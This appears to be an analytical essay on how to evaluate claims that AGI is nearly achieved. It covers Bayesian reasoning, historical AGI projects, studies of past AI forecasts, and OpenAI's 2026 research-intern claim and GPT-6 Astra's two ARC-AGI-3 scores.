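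Suppose that 2% of AGI projects at some time are truly close to success, and that these are three times as likely as the others to say so. Out of 1,000 projects, 20 are close and 980 are not. If 60% of the close ones claim to be close, they make 12 claims. If 20% of the others do, they make 196. The chance that a project making the claim is right is then:

12 ÷ (12 + 196) = 5.8%, or about 6%

Suppose the probability that a project's AGI is nearly complete starts at 2%, and a claim that it is triples the odds. By Bayes' theorem, the probability rises to about 6%, so the claim is still about 94% likely to be wrong. With a starting figure of 10%, the result would be 25%. The 2% and the factor of three are illustrative, and people who disagree about a project often disagree mainly about the starting figure.

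How much a claim should raise the probability that AGI is nearly complete depends on what the project loses if the claim is false. If a project far from its goal can attract investors by claiming to be close, and loses nothing when it turns out to be wrong, it will make the claim almost as often as a project that really is close. A claim deserves more weight if an independent panel has to review it, as OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Microsoft required. If a project merely repeats its claim a year later, the probability should hardly change.

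Independent tests can change this probability much more. Suppose that 80% of the projects close to AGI would pass a test on unfamiliar tasks and only 8% of the others would. Among the 208 projects making the claim, about 10 close ones and 16 others would pass, so a pass would raise the probability from 6% to 38%. A failure would lower it to about 1%, which is less than it was before the project made the claim.

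### Testing "given adequate funding"

If a project never gets the money it asked for, its conditional forecast stays untested, so the missed date is neither a near success nor a failure.

Projects that received the money they requested are a useful check. Japan's Fifth Generation project got its full budget and an extra year, and Cyc had steady funding for decades, but neither reached its main goal. Neural networks are the best example of funding helping, because their results kept improving as companies spent more on them.

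A claim that AGI is nearly complete should also state, before anyone funds the work, how much money the team needs, how long it will take and what it will produce. Funders can then measure cost overruns the same way they measure delays. If a team says it needs $10 million, spends $5 million and then says it needs another $10 million, it is no closer to finishing by its own estimate, but nobody would notice without the original figure.

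The most useful test is to ask what technical result the money would buy. A team might say that $2 million would make its program a hundred times faster, and that the faster program would learn 500 new words from conversation. If the program reaches that speed but learns no more words than before, speed was not the main obstacle. Armstrong and Sotala call such forecasts "plans", because they predict that anyone who carries out a given plan will succeed.

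Funders can pay for a large engineering project and for more people to look for new ideas, but they can't schedule a conceptual breakthrough. According to Muehlhauser (2016), John McCarthy said in 1977 that AI needed such breakthroughs, and put the requirement at "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. He expected success in five to 500 years.

### Six projects compared

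| Project | How precise was the target? | Did outsiders test it? | Did the money arrive? | Did it meet the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARPY | Precise: 1,000 words, under 10% errors | Partly; the details of testing were in dispute | Yes, for the first phase | Probably |
| Fifth Generation | Precise for parts, vague for the whole | Partly; most reviewers were sympathetic | Yes, with an extra year | Met the lower speed target, but did not approach human intelligence |
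| Cyc | Dates and numbers of assertions, but no test of common sense | No published evaluation | Yes, but about half went on customers' work | No |
| Webmind | Dates, but no agreed test of intelligence | No | No; the company closed in 2001 | No, and its last dates are a weak test |
| OpenCog | Roadmap date of 2019–2021 | No known test of the whole design | Unclear | No |
| Human Brain Project | Ten years, but no test of when a simulation was good enough | Yes, an independent committee reviewed it | About €600 million of €1 billion | No |

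HARPY has the best record and the narrowest target, which made success easier to achieve and recognise. It was not an AGI, and nobody should expect a project with a harder goal to match its record. Lack of money explains Webmind's missed dates in 2002 and 2003 better than it explains any other failure in the table. The table covers six well-known projects, not a random sample, so it can't give a success rate for AGI projects in general.

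### What studies of past forecasts found

Armstrong and Sotala examined how well experts predict the arrival of AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for the Singularity Institute, had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median expert's answer in a survey. If a prediction was for AI slightly below or above human level, he used its date unchanged.

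The experts' predicted dates were often fifty years apart. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 (39%) from journalists, writers and other non-experts. The pattern was much the same for 15 predictions that had already failed. The study found little support for the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of the 55 predictions it could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

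Research on expert judgement gives reason to expect poor results. Experts do best when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, but nobody has had that experience with AGI.

The study has several limits. One person made most of the judgement calls. About two thirds of the expert predictions fell outside the 16-to-25-year window, and the study describes the clustering as weak evidence. A prediction could count as failed only if its date had passed by 2012, so the failed group could not include the longest forecasts of its time. Many of the other predictions are still open, since the median of all the dates was 2030.

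AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a later edit of the data. The editors removed duplicates, surveys that had been counted as single predictions, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries collected in a biased way. They also added a few entries, which brought the total to 65. They did not repeat the original analysis, but they noticed that people who volunteered a prediction in public tended to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys.

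In predictions made since 2000, the median date for AGI was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. Part of this gap probably comes from self-selection, because someone who thinks AGI is a century away has less reason to join an AGI project. AGI researchers may also understand the subject better. But a backer who asks only them will hear earlier dates than the wider field would give.

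Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from just three groups: the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists who knew one another in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A search through different social networks might have produced quite different dates. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) instead examines five well-known cases closely, including the Dartmouth proposal.

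### Simon's and Minsky's predictions

People who doubt current claims about AGI often quote Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky. Muehlhauser skimmed or read several histories of AI, then looked up many of the original predictions in context. He concluded that over-optimism was real between 1956 and 1973, but later writers often exaggerate it.

In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The prediction was precise enough to check, and it was thirty years too early. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because on the same page Simon expected people to keep their comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving machinery and dealing with customers.

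The context is only a partial defense of Simon. Comparative advantage is about which work is profitable to give to machines, so people could keep some jobs even if machines could do all of them. But Simon also predicted what machines would be capable of, and by 1980 that prediction had turned out to be wrong.

Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, he was wrong. It is much less certain that he made his most famous prediction. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described the robot Shakey as almost ready to explore the moon when it could barely get along a corridor. Anyone who uses the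 quotation as evidence should mention the dispute.

The mathematician I.J. Good is a better example of slip, because he gave dates in his own writing. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. In 1970 he predicted an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. His date moved 16 years later in eight years, a slip of two years for each year that passed.

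Most of Simon's and Minsky's colleagues published no dates, and a 1972 survey suggests that many were more cautious. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. On most definitions of AGI, the largest group was right and the other two were too early, since machines had not reached that level by 2022.

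Muehlhauser also found that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, not general intelligence. The collection he studied contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. It is therefore misleading to say that the field has always promised AGI within twenty years. The early failed forecasts came from a few people, and many date from one period.

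### Sceptics who were wrong

A test that caught only failed promises would reward anyone who always predicts that AGI won't arrive. If AGI arrives within the next fifty years, a person who predicts every January that it won't arrive that year will be right 49 times but will miss its arrival. Sceptical forecasts therefore need the same test as hopeful ones, starting with whether they give a date and define AGI.

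Some confident claims about the limits of AI were badly wrong. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation needs intuition, which computers could not have. Muehlhauser thinks Taube also argued against machine learning altogether, while admitting that programs had already learned to play games such as checkers. John Pierce reportedly thought it was impossible for computers to understand speech. Lenat expected statistical methods to fail on sentences that language models were getting right by 2020. Goertzel said in 2020 that deep neural networks would soon stall, but they improved greatly.

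Other sceptics did much better, usually because they criticised something specific. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, published by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in 1965, attacked the AI methods of the time. Muehlhauser found it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus sometimes wrote that a task was impossible for a digital computer when he meant a computer programmed with those methods. Some of his statements were wrong if taken literally, so anyone scoring him has to decide whether to test the literal claim or the intended one.

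Claude Shannon was more careful in 1963, when he wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve networks "within the next decade or two" unless there was a breakthrough in understanding the brain. His prediction included a time frame and a condition, and it was about right, since the method that revived neural networks became well known in 1986.

Many experts have also been too cautious recently. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, most were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Matthews admits that he once thought building a career on AI becoming enormously important was a bad bet, and that the people who did so were right. He had misjudged how important AI would become, but AI can be enormously important without being AGI.

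AI has mastered some tasks earlier than forecast and others later. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecasts for particular tasks with what happened. AI wrote simple sorting programs in 2021, five years ahead of the forecast, but when the article appeared it could not yet fold laundry as well as the best people, which forecasters had expected by about 2021. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites an analysis that found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting faster progress, based on 64 questions on a forecasting website.

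Sceptics can change their standards, just as projects can postpone their deadlines. Someone who says that no machine will write a good essay, and later says that essays never required intelligence, should explain what changed. It is fair to ask sceptics in advance which result would change their minds, and by how much.

### OpenAI's automated research intern

OpenAI made a claim in September 2026 that suits this procedure well. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, Sam Altman set goals in October 2025 for the company to have an AI assistant that could work like a research intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements".

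OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. This is a much smaller claim than having built AGI. OpenAI set a deadline for the intern and says it met it, so the slip is 0. It has not moved the 2028 date either.

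However, the definition doesn't specify a success rate or limit how much help the system may have. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether its agents had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

A second OpenAI report with the main title *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimated that agents working alone completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. These results may fit a description of the system as an intern who needs regular help, but they don't support a claim that it can usually work alone for days.

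Part of the improvement may come from a change in the tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. At those rates, agents given equal numbers of both tasks would succeed 52% of the time. Raising the share of monitoring tasks to three quarters would increase that to about 66% without any improvement in the agents.

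The amount of work agents do is even harder to interpret. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human labour. eWeek points out that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI says that code is easy to count but hard to relate to research progress, and that the tasks agents do worst will become the bottlenecks. If agents did three quarters of the work instantly, the remaining quarter would still take as long as before, so research could go at most four times as fast.

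An outside test produced less favourable results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which Epoch AI asked models to discover a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human researchers' method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI systems ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best achieved 15% of the gain from the researchers' method. But few interns could invent such a method, so the result is mainly relevant to OpenAI's goal for 2028. It is also an early result based on a single method.

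According to Infobae, the people who train OpenAI's models said that all the central pretraining ideas for GPT-6 Astra came from humans. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One researcher's idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. These are a few employees' accounts, but someone who doubts that AI can contribute research ideas should record them too.

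### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Brockman, the company's president, thinks the model qualifies as AGI. His own words were more cautious. In a press report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

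No test can settle a claim in that form. OpenAI's charter of 2018 did offer a definition, but Brockman did not apply it.

The most striking evidence at the launch was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan how to win. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% and said the model had reached the top of the benchmark. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports both that score and one of 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

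The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it saves. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 96.7% in that harness even with its reasoning setting turned off, much higher than its best score in the standard one.

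In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the standard harness understated what the company's models could do. With the two settings enabled, its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game, while no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. The argument is reasonable, because any developer using OpenAI's models can enable these settings.

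Both scores are therefore valid, but for different purposes. The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing models, since every model gets the same harness. The 99.9% shows what a developer can achieve with Astra and the software around it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including its own, compared 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise, so the harness is not a reason to dismiss the result.

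Results from other outside tests differed on how large an advance Astra was. It set a record on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. But the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it the same score on its general index as the model it replaced, according to The Next Web. OpenAI also changed five of its published figures after the launch. The published rate of invented answers for Astra went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%.

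ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It credits Astra with meaningful progress but is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the test's games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks. ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not raise the standard afterwards.

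ARC Prize wrongly predicted that AI systems would keep needing more moves than people to solve an unfamiliar game, even when they succeeded. In the harness with the extra features, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, based on ARC Prize's measurements of about 500 members of the public. Anyone who doubted that AGI was near because AI systems learned new games slowly should now give that reason much less weight.
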